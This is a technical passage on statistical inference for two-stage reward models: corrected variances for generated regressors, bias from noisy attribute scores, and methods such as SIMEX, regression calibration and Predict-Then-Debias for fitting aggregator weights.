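Experiments support the general point about shift, though not this exact mechanism. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on prompts from a different distribution than their training data, using a larger reward model as the trusted judge. One design, with a regularised single score, chose worse responses as $n$ grew. Another, which trains separate scores for quality and length, improved under best-of-$n$ but got worse when they used it for reinforcement learning, so separating out length isn't enough to make a reward safe to optimise. Neither design has second-stage weights fitted to noisy attribute scores, so we can't tell from these results how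 much harm biased weights do by themselves.

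## Why the second stage understates its uncertainty

If a developer collects new ratings, retrains the attribute heads and refits the aggregator to the same preference pairs, the attribute scores will change a little, and so will the weights. Standard regression software treats the scores as fixed, so the *naive standard error* it reports leaves out this variation and is usually too small, even when the weights are unbiased.

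Economists call this the generated-regressor problem, and the classic treatment is a 1984 paper by Adrian Pagan. They encountered it when they estimated something unobservable, such as people's expectations, with one model and then used the estimate in another. Murphy and Topel (2002), in *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models*, a reprint of their 1985 paper, warn that tests based on the naive standard errors are biased "even in large samples" and give a general correction.

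### Deriving the corrected variance

The derivation stacks the two fits into one system of equations. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the attribute predictor and $w$ the weights of a linear aggregator. Each stage chooses its estimates so that an average gradient equals zero:

$$\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_1}\psi_1(j;\hat\theta)=0, \qquad \frac{1}{n_2}\sum_{i=1}^{n_2}\psi_2(i;\hat w,\hat\theta)=0$$

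For a least-squares head, $\psi_1$ is the error in predicting a rating, multiplied by the features. For a Bradley-Terry aggregator, $\psi_2 = \big(1-\sigma(w^\top\Delta\hat a_i)\big)\,\Delta\hat a_i$, which is the difference in attribute scores multiplied by the probability the model gave to the losing response. The second equation depends on $\hat\theta$ through the attribute scores, but the first doesn't contain $w$, so errors pass only from the first stage to the second.

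Let $\theta^*$ and $w^*$ be the values that the two stages would reach with unlimited data. A first-order Taylor expansion of the second equation gives

$$\hat w - w^* \approx H^{-1}\Big[\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{n_2}\textstyle\sum_i \psi_2(i;w^*,\theta^*)}_{\text{luck in the preference data}} + \underbrace{G\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}_{\text{first-stage error}}\Big]$$

Here $H$ is the average curvature of the Bradley-Terry loss, and $G$ is the average change in $\psi_2$ per unit change in $\theta$. If the ratings and the preference pairs are independent samples, the variances of the two terms add:

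$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w) \approx \frac{1}{n_2}H^{-1}SH^{-1} + H^{-1}G\,V_1\,G^\top H^{-1}$$

$S$ is the variance of $\psi_2$ and $V_1$ is the variance of $\hat\theta$. The naive standard error comes from the first term alone.

The second term is easier to picture for a head with a single feature $h$, where $\hat a = \hat\theta h$. If the ratings make $\hat\theta$ 10% too large, the attribute scores are 10% too spread out, and the aggregator compensates with a weight about 9% too small. This error can't be detected from the preference pairs because all their scores are inflated by the same 10%.

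The corrected variance measures spread around $w^*$, which may be biased in the ways the previous section described. Correcting the standard error widens the interval but doesn't shift its center, so any such bias remains.

### The floor under the standard error

Since $n_2$ appears only in the first term, more preference data can't reduce the second. Suppose the naive standard error of a weight is 0.02 and the first stage contributes 0.05. The correct standard error is $\sqrt{0.02^2+0.05^2} \approx 0.054$. Ten times as many preference pairs would reduce the naive standard error to about 0.006 but the correct one only to about 0.050.

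| Data | Naive standard error | Correct standard error | Coverage of the naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.020 | 0.054 | 53% |
| Ten times the preference pairs | 0.006 | 0.050 | 19% |
| Four times the ratings | 0.020 | 0.032 | 78% |

The coverage figures assume a normally distributed estimate with no bias. Extra preference pairs make coverage worse because they shrink the interval but barely reduce the error. Four times the ratings would help the developer much more than ten times the pairs, although nothing in the naive output indicates this.

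### The Murphy-Topel formula

When the two stages share data, the two terms in the expansion are correlated. The Murphy-Topel formula allows for this. In the form that Hardin (2002), in *The robust variance estimator for two-stage models*, takes from a standard textbook, it is

$$V_{\text{MT}} = V_2 + V_2\big(C V_1 C^\top - R V_1 C^\top - C V_1 R^\top\big)V_2$$

- $V_1$ is the variance matrix of the first-stage parameters.
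- $V_2$ is the naive variance matrix of the weights.
- $C$ describes how strongly the second stage depends on $\theta$. It sums, over the preference data, the gradient of the second-stage log-likelihood with respect to $w$ times its gradient with respect to $\theta$. If the second-stage model is correct, $C$ is close to $-n_2 G$.
- $R$ describes the overlap between the stages. It sums the second-stage gradient times the first-stage gradient over the observations that both stages use, so it is zero for independent samples.

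Murphy and Topel's version requires a correct likelihood for each stage. The *sandwich* version needs only the two estimating equations. It stacks their derivatives in a matrix $A$ and the variances and covariances of their gradients in a matrix $B$, and the variance of all the parameters together is $A^{-1}BA^{-\top}$. The block for the weights is

$$V_{\text{S}} = V_{S2} + V_2\big(C^* V_{S1} C^{*\top} - R V_1 C^{*\top} - C^* V_1 R^\top\big)V_2$$

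$V_{S1}$ and $V_{S2}$ are the ordinary robust variances of each stage on its own, and $C^*$ uses second derivatives where $C$ uses products of gradients. *Two-Stage Estimation of Population Abundance with Robust Inference under Interacting Survey Protocols* (2026) derives a variance of this kind by the same Taylor expansion and calls it the "hamburger". *Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models* (2026) gives the correction for a probit second stage, which uses the normal curve instead of the very similar logistic one.

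Developers should generally use the sandwich formula for a reward model, because the Bradley-Terry model at best approximates human choices. In Hardin's simulations, both formulas gave intervals with roughly the stated coverage when the models were correct. When the second-stage noise depended on one of the explanatory variables, the 95% Murphy-Topel interval for that variable's coefficient contained the true value only 88% of the time with 1,000 observations, compared with 95% for the sandwich interval. The sandwich estimates were more erratic in small samples. Preference data also need an adjustment that these simulations didn't, because pairs with the same prompt or annotator aren't independent. A developer should sum the gradients within each such group before computing $B$.

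The computation is manageable for linear heads and a short list of weights. Hole's *Calculating Murphy–Topel variance estimates in Stata* simplifies Hardin's procedure by using each observation's gradient, which machine learning software also computes. With 4,096 features, each head's $V_1$ is a large matrix but still practical to invert. The computation is much harder for ArmoRM's gating network, because the weights are the output of a neural network and there is no short list of coefficients to put error bars on.

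### Hardin's credit-card example

Hardin applied both corrections to data on 100 credit card applicants. A logistic regression first estimated the probability that each application succeeded, based on age, income, home ownership and self-employment. A Poisson regression then used that probability, along with age, income and monthly spending, to predict the number of derogatory reports on the applicant's credit record.

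| Second-stage variable | Coefficient | Naive standard error | Murphy-Topel | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of approval | 4.63 | 3.66 | 10.83 | 8.20 |
| Monthly spending | −0.0069 | 0.0020 | 0.0043 | 0.0030 |

The correction doubles or triples the standard error on the generated variable. The standard error on spending also rises, even though spending comes straight from the data and involves no first-stage model, because the second stage has to separate its effect from that of a variable that is only roughly estimated. Spending looks highly significant in the naive output (p = 0.001), but its p-value is about 0.02 with the sandwich estimator and 0.11 with Murphy-Topel. In a reward model, the estimated effect of an exactly measured attribute such as length can lose precision in the same way if the helpfulness score is uncertain.

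This example is closer to a worst case than a typical one, because the sample is tiny and the first stage barely predicts approval (joint significance test, p = 0.07). The two corrections would agree in a large sample if both models were correct, so the gap between 10.83 and 8.20 reflects the small sample, a wrong model or both. An attribute head with 240,000 ratings should need a much smaller correction.

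### When the correction vanishes

The first-stage term disappears when $G = 0$, that is, when a small change in $\theta$ leaves the average second-stage gradient where it was. *Finite-Sample Properties of Model Specification Tests for Multivariate Dynamic Regression Models* (2026) states the same condition for time-series regressions. For a correctly specified Bradley-Terry aggregator,

$$G = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma'(w^\top\Delta\hat a)\;\Delta\hat a\; w^\top\frac{\partial \Delta\hat a}{\partial\theta^\top}\right]$$

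so each attribute's error enters multiplied by that attribute's own weight. If every estimated attribute has a true weight of zero, $G$ is zero too, which makes the naive test of "none of these attributes matters" valid. That is seldom the hypothesis of interest. A naive test that one particular weight is zero is still unsafe when other attributes have nonzero weights, as the spending coefficient shows.

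The term also becomes negligible if the first stage has far more data than the second. *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) treats the two sample sizes as growing in proportion, so that both kinds of uncertainty matter, and notes that first-stage uncertainty drops out if the first-stage sample grows faster. ArmoRM has the opposite imbalance, with far more preference pairs in the second stage than ratings for any attribute in the first.

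For a prompted judge, the formula gives the naive standard error because there is no fitted $\hat\theta$ and hence no $V_1$. This standard error may still be too small, because the formula covers only sampling error and has no term for the choice of judge.

### Using the same data twice

The $R$ terms arise when the two stages share data. *Simpler Standard Errors for Multi-Stage Regression-Based Estimators* (Terza, 2014) shows that they vanish when the second stage is a maximum likelihood or nonlinear least-squares fit, which leaves the simpler correction $V_2 + V_2CV_1C^\top V_2$. This would cover a Bradley-Terry aggregator, so the developer wouldn't need to track which responses appear in both stages. But the result relies on the aggregator's error in predicting each preference label being unrelated to the noise in the ratings.

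ArmoRM's data probably violate that condition, because some of the same GPT-4 ratings are used in both stages. If GPT-4 overrates responses with a certain feature, the head's scores become too spread out, which lowers the fitted weight. But those responses also win more comparisons, which raises the weight. The two effects partly cancel, so the weight can vary less between samples than the formula for independent data implies.

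In the extreme case, the preference data repeat the attribute ratings. Suppose the aggregator is a linear regression whose outcome is the rating that trained the head, on the same responses. The fitted weight is then exactly 1 in every sample, so its true standard error is zero and the naive one is too large rather than too small. Although the weight never varies, it does not measure what people value. Fitting the two stages to separate prompts would remove the sampling error they share, but it would leave less data for each and would not remove any systematic mistakes that GPT-4 makes in both.

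### Too narrow, or in the wrong place?

The intervals discussed so far are centred in the right place but too narrow. Battaglia and colleagues find almost the opposite, that two-stage intervals have the "correct width but incorrect centering", and they call the usual concern about standard errors misplaced.

Their result is a limit theorem for a linear regression of an outcome on latent variables $a_i$, with estimates $\hat a_i$ in their place. They let the estimates improve as the sample grows, at a rate that keeps measurement error and sampling error comparable:

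$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n \hat a_i(\hat a_i - a_i)^\top \;\to\; \kappa\,\Omega$$

$\Omega$ is a fixed matrix and $\kappa$ gives the size of the measurement error relative to the sampling error. Without other covariates, the fitted weights then satisfy

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat w - w) \;\to\; N\big(-\kappa\, Q^{-1}\Omega\, w,\;\; Q^{-1}\Sigma\, Q^{-1}\big), \qquad Q=\mathbb{E}[a_ia_i^\top],\quad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[e_i^2a_ia_i^\top]$$

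where $e_i$ is the regression error. The variance is exactly what a regression on the true attributes would have, and ordinary robust standard errors estimate it correctly. Only the centre moves. If $\kappa = 0$, the naive interval is valid, and if the measurement error doesn't shrink at all, its coverage falls to zero as $n$ grows.

The shrinking error is a mathematical device, and real judges aren't expected to improve at a set rate as preference pairs are added. Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026), in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels*, point out that with classical error, the condition requires the error variance to fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Bias is proportional to this variance, so it falls at the same rate as the standard error, and the ratio between them stays constant. The theorem can then describe a real dataset that has both bias and sampling error.

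In a simulation by Battaglia and colleagues, mislabelling a yes-or-no attribute in 1.2% of 25,000 observations was enough to make a nominal 95% interval cover the true coefficient, which was 2, only about 5% of the time. Coverage was this low because the bias, by a rough calculation, was about 0.05, which is small next to 2 but more than three times the standard error of about 0.014. In this design $\kappa$ is roughly 0.9, and with the same error rate and a million observations it would be above 5.

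The two results differ because they assume different things about how errors relate across observations. Split the error in each attribute score into two parts:

$$u_i \approx J_i(\hat\theta-\theta^*) + \varepsilon_i, \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial \hat a_i}{\partial \theta^\top}$$

The first part, the shared error from limited ratings, moves the weights up about as often as down over repeated retrainings, so it adds variance. The second part is separate for each response. If it is classical error, its effect averages out to the constant attenuation described in the previous section, which shifts the centre without adding variance. Battaglia and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare their theorem with Pagan's setting, where the left-hand side of their condition converges to a random quantity instead of a fixed matrix.

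Whether a shared error counts as variance or bias depends partly on which steps one imagines repeating. A developer with one set of frozen heads has only one draw of $\hat\theta$, so even with unlimited preference pairs the weights would converge to a slightly wrong value. The 0.05 in the earlier table describes how far that value is likely to be from the correct one.

| First-stage error | Shared by all pairs? | Main effect on the weights | Does a corrected standard error cover it? |
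|---|---|---|---|
| Regression head with many ratings per coefficient | Yes | Extra variance | Yes |
| Regression head with few ratings per coefficient | Yes, but spread over thousands of features | Extra variance and bias | Only the variance |
| Random variation in a judge's verdicts | No | Bias | No |
| A judge that applies the wrong standard | Yes | Fixed shift | No |

The Taylor expansion doesn't fully explain the second row, because it leaves out the square of $\hat\theta-\theta^*$. This squared error doesn't average to zero over retrainings, and it adds spread to the scores as random noise does. It is the classical-like error of the previous section, which is tiny for a head with many ratings per coefficient.

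Neither theory helps much with the last row. *Can Respondent-Level AI Measures Recover Individual and Group-Level Associations?* (2026) notes that generated-regressor theory usually assumes the first stage converges to a well-defined target, but an AI-derived measure need not converge to the survey answer it stands in for, however large the sample. *When Predictions Become Regressors* avoids this difficulty by assuming no model error, so the weight refers to the model's own average output, whatever that output measures.

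The two problems can also occur together. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) lists both bias and understated variance among the consequences of treating predictions as data, and notes that high predictive accuracy rules out neither. For example, the pipeline in *CurveShift* (2026), which evaluates AI agents, estimates each model's ability from easy and medium tasks, then treats that estimate as exact when fitting hard tasks. When the true effect was zero, the pipeline returned between +0.04 and +0.08. An earlier check missed this bias because it held ability at its true value, so a simulation meant to test a two-stage reward model should re-estimate the first stage in every run.

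For reward models with large preference datasets, bias is probably a bigger problem than overly narrow intervals whenever the scores come from a judge. With a million pairs, a true weight of 1 and score differences with a variance of 1, the naive standard error is about 0.003. A reliability of 0.99 creates a bias of about 0.01, more than three times as large. In *When Predictions Become Regressors*, correcting for noise in a measure of gendered speech in German parliamentary data increased most of the estimated effects by 50–100%, which suggests that real biases can be much larger. When the scores come from regression heads trained on the same kinds of responses as the preference pairs, the remaining error is mostly Berkson error, which causes little bias in linear weights, so the overly narrow intervals matter more.

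### From weights to rewards

Uncertain weights don't necessarily mean an uncertain reward. What matters for comparing two responses is the estimated margin $\hat D = \hat w^\top \Delta\hat a$, in which both factors contain error. The *delta method* approximates its variance by treating $\hat D$ as linear in small errors:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat D) \approx \underbrace{\Delta\hat a^\top\, \mathrm{Var}(\hat w)\, \Delta\hat a}_{\text{weights}} + \underbrace{w^\top J\, V_1 J^\top w}_{\text{attribute scores}} + \underbrace{2\,\Delta\hat a^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\hat w,\hat\theta)\, J^\top w}_{\text{covariance}}$$

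with $J = \partial\Delta\hat a/\partial\theta^\top$ for the pair in question. The covariance comes from the stacked sandwich matrix, which covers all the parameters. The Murphy-Topel formula gives only the block for the weights, an advantage of the sandwich that Hardin also mentions.

The covariance term is often negative, because the aggregator compensates for first-stage errors. In the one-feature example, a $\hat\theta$ that is 10% too large produces a weight about 9% too small, so their product is exactly right. All the first-stage uncertainty cancels from the reward, though the weight remains uncertain. A developer who corrected the weights' standard errors but left out the covariance would overstate the uncertainty of the reward.

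The cancellation is only partial when there are more features than attributes. To first order, the first-stage error left in the reward is the residual from regressing the shared reward error on the attribute differences. A head on Llama-3 8B features can have errors in 4,096 directions, while a linear aggregator on 19 attributes can absorb errors in at most 19. The compensation is also fitted to the preference data, so the errors in the weights and the scores may no longer offset each other on responses of a different kind.

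Existing methods for single-stage reward models compute the first of the three terms. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, explains that preference learning on feature differences is a generalised linear model, so standard tools give confidence intervals for differences in reward. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares several ways of estimating reward uncertainty. One puts a linear head on a language model's features $z$ and reports the standard deviation $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$, with $H$ built from feature differences in the training pairs. Applying this method to attribute scores would be the naive calculation, because it treats $z$ as exact.

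*RewardUQ* reports a calibration error below 0.01 for its bounds on preference probabilities. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the metric penalises only bounds that exclude the observed frequency. A very wide bound would therefore score perfectly.

The variance of a difference is also easy to get wrong. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, fit a reward model together with parameters for how reliably different annotators choose the better answer. They show that estimating these reliability parameters adds variance to the reward, much as a first stage does. In simulations, their intervals for the reward parameters covered the true values 95–96% of the time. But to test whether two answers have different rewards, they add the variances of the two rewards, on the grounds that the answers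 come from different language models and are independent.

Independent answers still get their rewards from the same estimated parameters, so the errors in those rewards are correlated. For a linear reward with features $\phi$ and parameter variance $V$, the correct variance is

$$(\phi_0-\phi_1)^\top V(\phi_0-\phi_1) = \phi_0^\top V\phi_0 + \phi_1^\top V\phi_1 - 2\,\phi_0^\top V\phi_1$$

If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 and their errors correlate at 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.45. Adding the variances as if the errors were independent gives a standard deviation of 1.41, which would hide many real differences. If the errors were negatively correlated, adding the variances would understate the standard deviation and make the test overconfident.

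### From a margin to a probability

Suppose the estimated margin between two responses is 2. The Bradley-Terry model then gives a preference probability of $\sigma(2) \approx 88\%$, which treats the margin as exact. If the margin could plausibly be 0 or 4, the probability should be an average over those possibilities. The shape of the logistic curve puts that average below 88%, because a margin of 4 would raise the probability by only 10 percentage points, while a margin of 0 would lower it by 38.

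For a normally distributed margin with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the approximation from the previous section applies again:

$$P(y^+\succ y^-) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

With $m = 2$ and $s = 2$, the probability is about 78%. For probit models, the corresponding average has an exact formula, which *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) uses to predict which of two language models a user will prefer.

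A naive calculation can miss most of this uncertainty. In a made-up example, the weights contribute 1.5 to the variance of the margin, the attribute scores contribute 4.0 and the covariance contributes −1.5, for a total of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 2. If only 0.5 of the weights' contribution comes from the limited number of preference pairs, the naive variance is 0.5. Averaging over it gives 86%, barely different from the result of ignoring uncertainty altogether.

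The variance in this formula should include uncertainty about the parameters but not the leftover error on each response. The aggregator learned from noisy scores, so its fitted weights have already shrunk to reflect the typical leftover error, and including that error in the variance would count it twice. The variance should include the leftover error when the goal is to estimate how far apart the true rewards are rather than to predict which response an annotator would pick.

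Averaging over the uncertainty in a margin never changes which of two responses is favoured, but it can change which comparison is more certain. A margin of 1.5 with no uncertainty gives the favoured response an 82% chance of being preferred, compared with 78% for a margin of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. But the expected margin in the second case is still 2, so a policy trained to maximise expected reward will favour the larger, less certain margin unless the training objective accounts for the variance.

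## Correcting the weights with a small set of trusted ratings

Developers can correct an aggregator's weights with a *validation sample*, a small set of responses that have both predicted attribute scores and trusted human ratings. Comparing the scores with the ratings shows how the scores are wrong, and several statistical methods use that information to correct the weights. Methods that assume less about the errors generally need more ratings.

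### Extrapolating to zero noise

*SIMEX*, short for simulation-extrapolation, needs no trusted ratings if the developer knows the variance of the errors. The developer adds noise to the attribute scores, refits the aggregator, repeats this with more noise, and plots how each weight changes as the noise increases. Extending each curve back to zero error gives the corrected weight.

In the earlier worked example, people value helpfulness with a weight of 1 and length with a weight of 0, the two correlate at 0.5, and the helpfulness score has an error variance of 0.5. For a linear aggregator, SIMEX gives:

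| Error variance in the helpfulness score | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (noise added) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 (noise added) | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 (original scores) | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0 (quadratic curve, extended) | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 0 (truth) | 1 | 0 |

The quadratic curve removes about 60% of the bias. It misses the rest because the real curve bends more sharply near zero than a quadratic can.

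SIMEX is easy to use with a Bradley-Terry aggregator because it only requires refitting the same model. However, it assumes classical error, which is plausible for a prompted judge but not for a regression head. If a head's scores are conditional means with variance 1, and the variance they leave unexplained is 0.5, a linear aggregator already finds the correct weight of 1. SIMEX with the same quadratic curve would wrongly raise it to 1.5.

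The error variance has to come from somewhere, and one cheap source is a second judge. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) scores occupations with two of Anthropic's models, Haiku and Sonnet, and estimates reliability from their disagreement:

$$\hat L = 1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat a^{\text{Haiku}}-\hat a^{\text{Sonnet}})}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat a^{\text{Haiku}})}$$

This requires the two models' errors to be independent, which seems doubtful for models from one company. If both scores have the error variance of the worked example and their errors correlate at 0.6, the formula gives a reliability of 0.87, but the true value is 0.67. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* treats the very strong relationship between the two sets of scores as direct evidence of classical error, but shared errors would also strengthen that relationship.

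### Regression calibration

*Regression calibration* replaces each attribute score with an estimate of the true value. The developer regresses the trusted ratings on the predicted scores in the validation sample, applies the fitted equation to the scores in all the preference data, and fits the aggregator as usual. This turns classical error into Berkson error, which does not bias linear weights. If the scores are already conditional means, calibration leaves them unchanged.

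The regression for each attribute must include the scores for all the others. In the worked example, the best estimate of true helpfulness is 0.6 times the helpfulness score plus 0.2 times length, and an aggregator fitted to that estimate and length has the correct weights of 1 and 0. If the developer calibrates helpfulness on its own score alone, the weights are 0.9 and 0.2, so calibration doesn't reduce the excess weight on length. For preference data, the regression should also use differences between the two responses in a pair, because differences are usually less reliable than single scores.

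A weight of 1 on calibrated helpfulness is equivalent to weights of 0.6 on the raw score and 0.2 on length, so the reward is the same as the uncorrected aggregator's. The weights now describe what people value, but a policy would still earn reward for padding its answers. To stop rewarding length, the developer has to apply the corrected weights to the raw scores, which makes the reward a worse predictor for existing responses, as the earlier comparison of prediction errors showed.

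Kluger and colleagues point out in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* that SIMEX and regression calibration both rely on *nondifferential* error. Neither method therefore allows for the label-dependent errors described earlier, which are likely when GPT-4 supplies both the ratings and the preferences.

### Subtracting an estimated bias

Battaglia and colleagues derive a formula for the bias, estimate it from a validation sample of $m$ observations, and subtract it. Their method also requires the errors to be unrelated to the unexplained part of the outcome. For a linear regression on one yes-or-no label, the corrected weight is

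$$\hat w_{\text{bc}} = \hat w\left(1+\frac{\widehat{FP}}{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat a)}\right), \qquad \widehat{FP}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \hat a_i(1-a_i)$$

where $\widehat{FP}$ is the share of validation cases that the classifier wrongly marked "yes". In a rubric, that would be the share of responses to which the judge wrongly gave credit for a criterion.

In their simulation with 1.2% of labels wrong, described earlier, a correction based on 1,000 validation cases raises coverage from about 5% to close to 95%. A rough calculation from their settings shows what each approach costs:

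| Method | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Naive fit to 25,000 predicted labels | −0.05 | 0.014 |
| Fit to 1,000 human labels only | 0 | 0.070 |
| Bias correction | under 0.01 | 0.024 |

The 1,000 validation cases contain only five or six false positives on average, so $\widehat{FP}$ is quite uncertain. This uncertainty contributes more to the corrected standard error than the 25,000 observations do. In theory it vanishes in large samples, but Battaglia and colleagues recommend including it anyway, which seems clearly right.

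They compare their correction with an instrumental-variable method from several recent papers. It regresses true labels on predicted labels in the validation sample, then regresses the outcome on the fitted values in the full dataset. Despite the name, this is regression calibration. The method's intervals were too narrow and covered the truth much less often than they should have, because the theory behind them requires $m$ and $n$ to be of similar size, and here the uncertainty in the first regression dominates. This is the generated-regressor problem again, so regression calibration itself probably isn't at fault, and standard errors that fully accounted for the small validation sample should help.

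The correction also changed conclusions when Battaglia and colleagues applied it to real data. They related wages in job adverts to a language model's labels for remote work, and most of the naive estimates fell outside the corrected intervals. Their formulas cover category labels and topic models in linear regression, so a Bradley-Terry aggregator would need its own derivation. For cases without a formula, Battaglia and colleagues offer joint maximum likelihood. The validation sample must grow faster than $\sqrt n$. For a million preference pairs, $\sqrt n$ is 1,000, so developers would probably need several thousand rated pairs.

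### Filling in the missing ratings

*Multiple imputation* treats the true attributes of unrated responses as missing data. The developer uses the validation sample to model the true ratings given everything observed, including the preference label. They then draw several plausible sets of ratings from this model, fit the aggregator to each, and combine the results. The spread between fits reflects uncertainty about the ratings.

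Multiple imputation allows differential error because the imputation model can include the preference label, but the developer has to model the distribution of the ratings correctly. Kluger and colleagues cite experiments by Proctor and colleagues (2023) in which, in some cases, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value less than 80% of the time. *Imputation-Powered Inference* (Zhao and Candès, 2025) similarly describes multiple imputation as the gold standard when its assumptions hold but fragile when they don't.

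### Predict-Then-Debias

The *Predict-Then-Debias* estimator doesn't need a model of the errors. It uses the validation sample to measure how much the errors change the weights, and then applies that change to the weights from the large dataset:

$$\hat w_{\text{PTD}} = \hat w_{\text{big}} + \big(\hat w_{\text{true}}-\hat w_{\text{val}}\big)$$

- $\hat w_{\text{big}}$ comes from the large dataset with predicted attributes.
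- $\hat w_{\text{val}}$ comes from the validation sample with predicted attributes.
- $\hat w_{\text{true}}$ comes from the validation sample with trusted ratings.

With enough data, $\hat w_{\text{big}}$ and $\hat w_{\text{val}}$ approach the same biased value and cancel, which leaves the correct weights. This works however bad the predictions are, although bad predictions make the estimate noisier. For independent samples, the variance of each weight is

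$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_{\text{big}})+\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_{\text{true}}-\hat w_{\text{val}})$$

The first term is small because the dataset is large. The second is small when the predictions are good, because the two fits then use the same outcomes and nearly the same inputs.

If the predictions are poor, however, the basic estimator can be less precise than $\hat w_{\text{true}}$ alone. A *tuning matrix* $M$ prevents this by controlling how much to rely on the predictions:

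$$\hat w_{M} = \hat w_{\text{true}} + M\big(\hat w_{\text{big}}-\hat w_{\text{val}}\big), \qquad M_{\text{opt}} = \mathrm{Cov}(\hat w_{\text{true}},\hat w_{\text{val}})\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_{\text{val}})+\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_{\text{big}})\big]^{-1}$$

Setting $M$ to zero ignores the predictions, and setting it to the identity matrix gives the basic version. For a single weight, the best choice of $M$ gives a variance $1-(1-\pi)\rho^2$ times that of the ratings-only estimate, where $\pi$ is the share of observations with trusted ratings and $\rho$ is the correlation between an observation's influence on the fit with trusted ratings and its influence on the fit with predictions. If $\rho = 0.9$ and 4% of observations have trusted ratings, the variance falls by 78%, as it would with about four and a half times as many trusted ratings.

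Kluger and colleagues tested Predict-Then-Debias on regressions with predicted inputs, which is the case that matters for an aggregator. In one experiment, they modelled house prices from income, night-time light and road density. Each of 10,000 simulations drew 40,000 records, of which 1,500 had every variable measured. For the rest, they used predictions of light and road density from daytime satellite images. The naive fit consistently overestimated the coefficient on light. The fit to the 1,500 complete records was unbiased but so noisy that it sometimes did worse than the naive one. Predict-Then-Debias was approximately unbiased and less variable than the fit to complete records.

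In seven further experiments on four datasets, its 90% intervals mostly had coverage close to 90% or slightly higher. The naive bias often didn't shrink the weights towards zero, so a developer can't assume that the true weights are larger than the fitted ones. The basic version sometimes gave much wider intervals than the complete records alone. A full tuning matrix gave slightly narrower intervals than a diagonal one but slightly worse coverage, and Kluger and colleagues recommend the diagonal version as the default.

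### Why correcting the loss is harder

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the same three ingredients but corrects the loss function instead of the weights:

$$\mathcal L(w)=\underbrace{\mathcal L_{\text{big}}(w;\hat a)}_{\text{predicted, large dataset}}+\underbrace{\mathcal L_{\text{val}}(w;a)}_{\text{trusted, validation}}-\underbrace{\mathcal L_{\text{val}}(w;\hat a)}_{\text{predicted, validation}}$$

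Researchers have mostly used PPI when the predicted variable is the outcome. In a linear or logistic regression, the curvature of the loss depends only on the inputs, so the curvatures of the two validation terms cancel. The remaining loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, with a single minimum that standard software can find.

When the predicted variables are inputs, the curvatures no longer cancel. For a linear aggregator, the curvature of the corrected loss is

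$$\widehat{\mathrm{Cov}}_{\text{big}}(\hat a)+\widehat{\mathrm{Cov}}_{\text{val}}(a)-\widehat{\mathrm{Cov}}_{\text{val}}(\hat a)$$

This estimate equals the true covariance of the attributes on average, but sampling noise can make it negative in some direction. Suppose two attributes have variance 1 and correlate at 0.95, and each score has independent error with variance 0.5. The true curvature of the loss in the direction that trades one attribute for the other is only 0.05. With 200 validation cases, the estimated curvature has a standard deviation of about 0.055, so it is negative in about 18% of samples. When it is negative, the loss decreases without bound in that direction. Strongly correlated attributes are a realistic concern because some of ArmoRM's attribute directions are similar.

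Zhao and Candès show that predicted inputs generally make the loss non-convex even for generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression. Their solution is to start from the ratings-only estimate and take a single Newton step, using the gradient of the corrected loss and the curvature from the trusted ratings:

$$\hat w = \hat w_{\text{true}} - \hat H_{\text{true}}^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal L(\hat w_{\text{true}})$$

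Predict-Then-Debias avoids the problem because each of its three fits is an ordinary convex one. Kluger and colleagues give examples in which each approach is the more precise of the two.

The basic form of PPI can also be less precise than using the trusted data alone. Gronsbell, Gao and colleagues (2026) derive exactly when this happens for predicted outcomes in *Another look at statistical inference with machine learning-imputed data*. For a single parameter, PPI improves precision only if the covariance between the true and predicted gradients is more than half the variance of the predicted gradient. They recommend Chen and Chen's (2000) estimator, which Predict-Then-Debias also builds on, because in large samples it is never less precise than using the trusted data alone.

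### Applying Predict-Then-Debias to a Bradley-Terry aggregator

**Choosing what to rate.** The developer draws a random sample of pairs from the preference data and has people rate both responses on every attribute that the aggregator uses. Raters shouldn't see the preference label or the predicted scores. The developer can sample some kinds of pair more heavily, such as maths solutions, as long as every pair has a known, nonzero chance of selection, which rules out picking only the pairs that look interesting. The fits then weight each pair to compensate for the uneven sampling. If many pairs share a prompt, it is safer to sample whole prompts and compute the intervals by resampling prompts.

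The attribute heads must not have been trained on the validation responses, because their errors would be smaller on those responses than on new ones. This requirement would be hard to meet for ArmoRM, whose two stages share several datasets.

**Fitting the three models.** All three fits minimise the same Bradley-Terry loss, with the same regularisation or preferably none. Suppose the score differences follow the worked example, with 1,000 rated pairs and a very large number of unrated ones. The results might look like this:

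| Fit | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted scores, unrated pairs | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Predicted scores, rated pairs | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Trusted ratings, rated pairs | 1.05 | −0.06 |
| Corrected | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The rated pairs happen to make helpfulness look slightly too important. This error appears in both fits to those pairs, so subtracting one fit from the other removes most of it. The developer can then estimate a diagonal tuning matrix and bootstrap the intervals.

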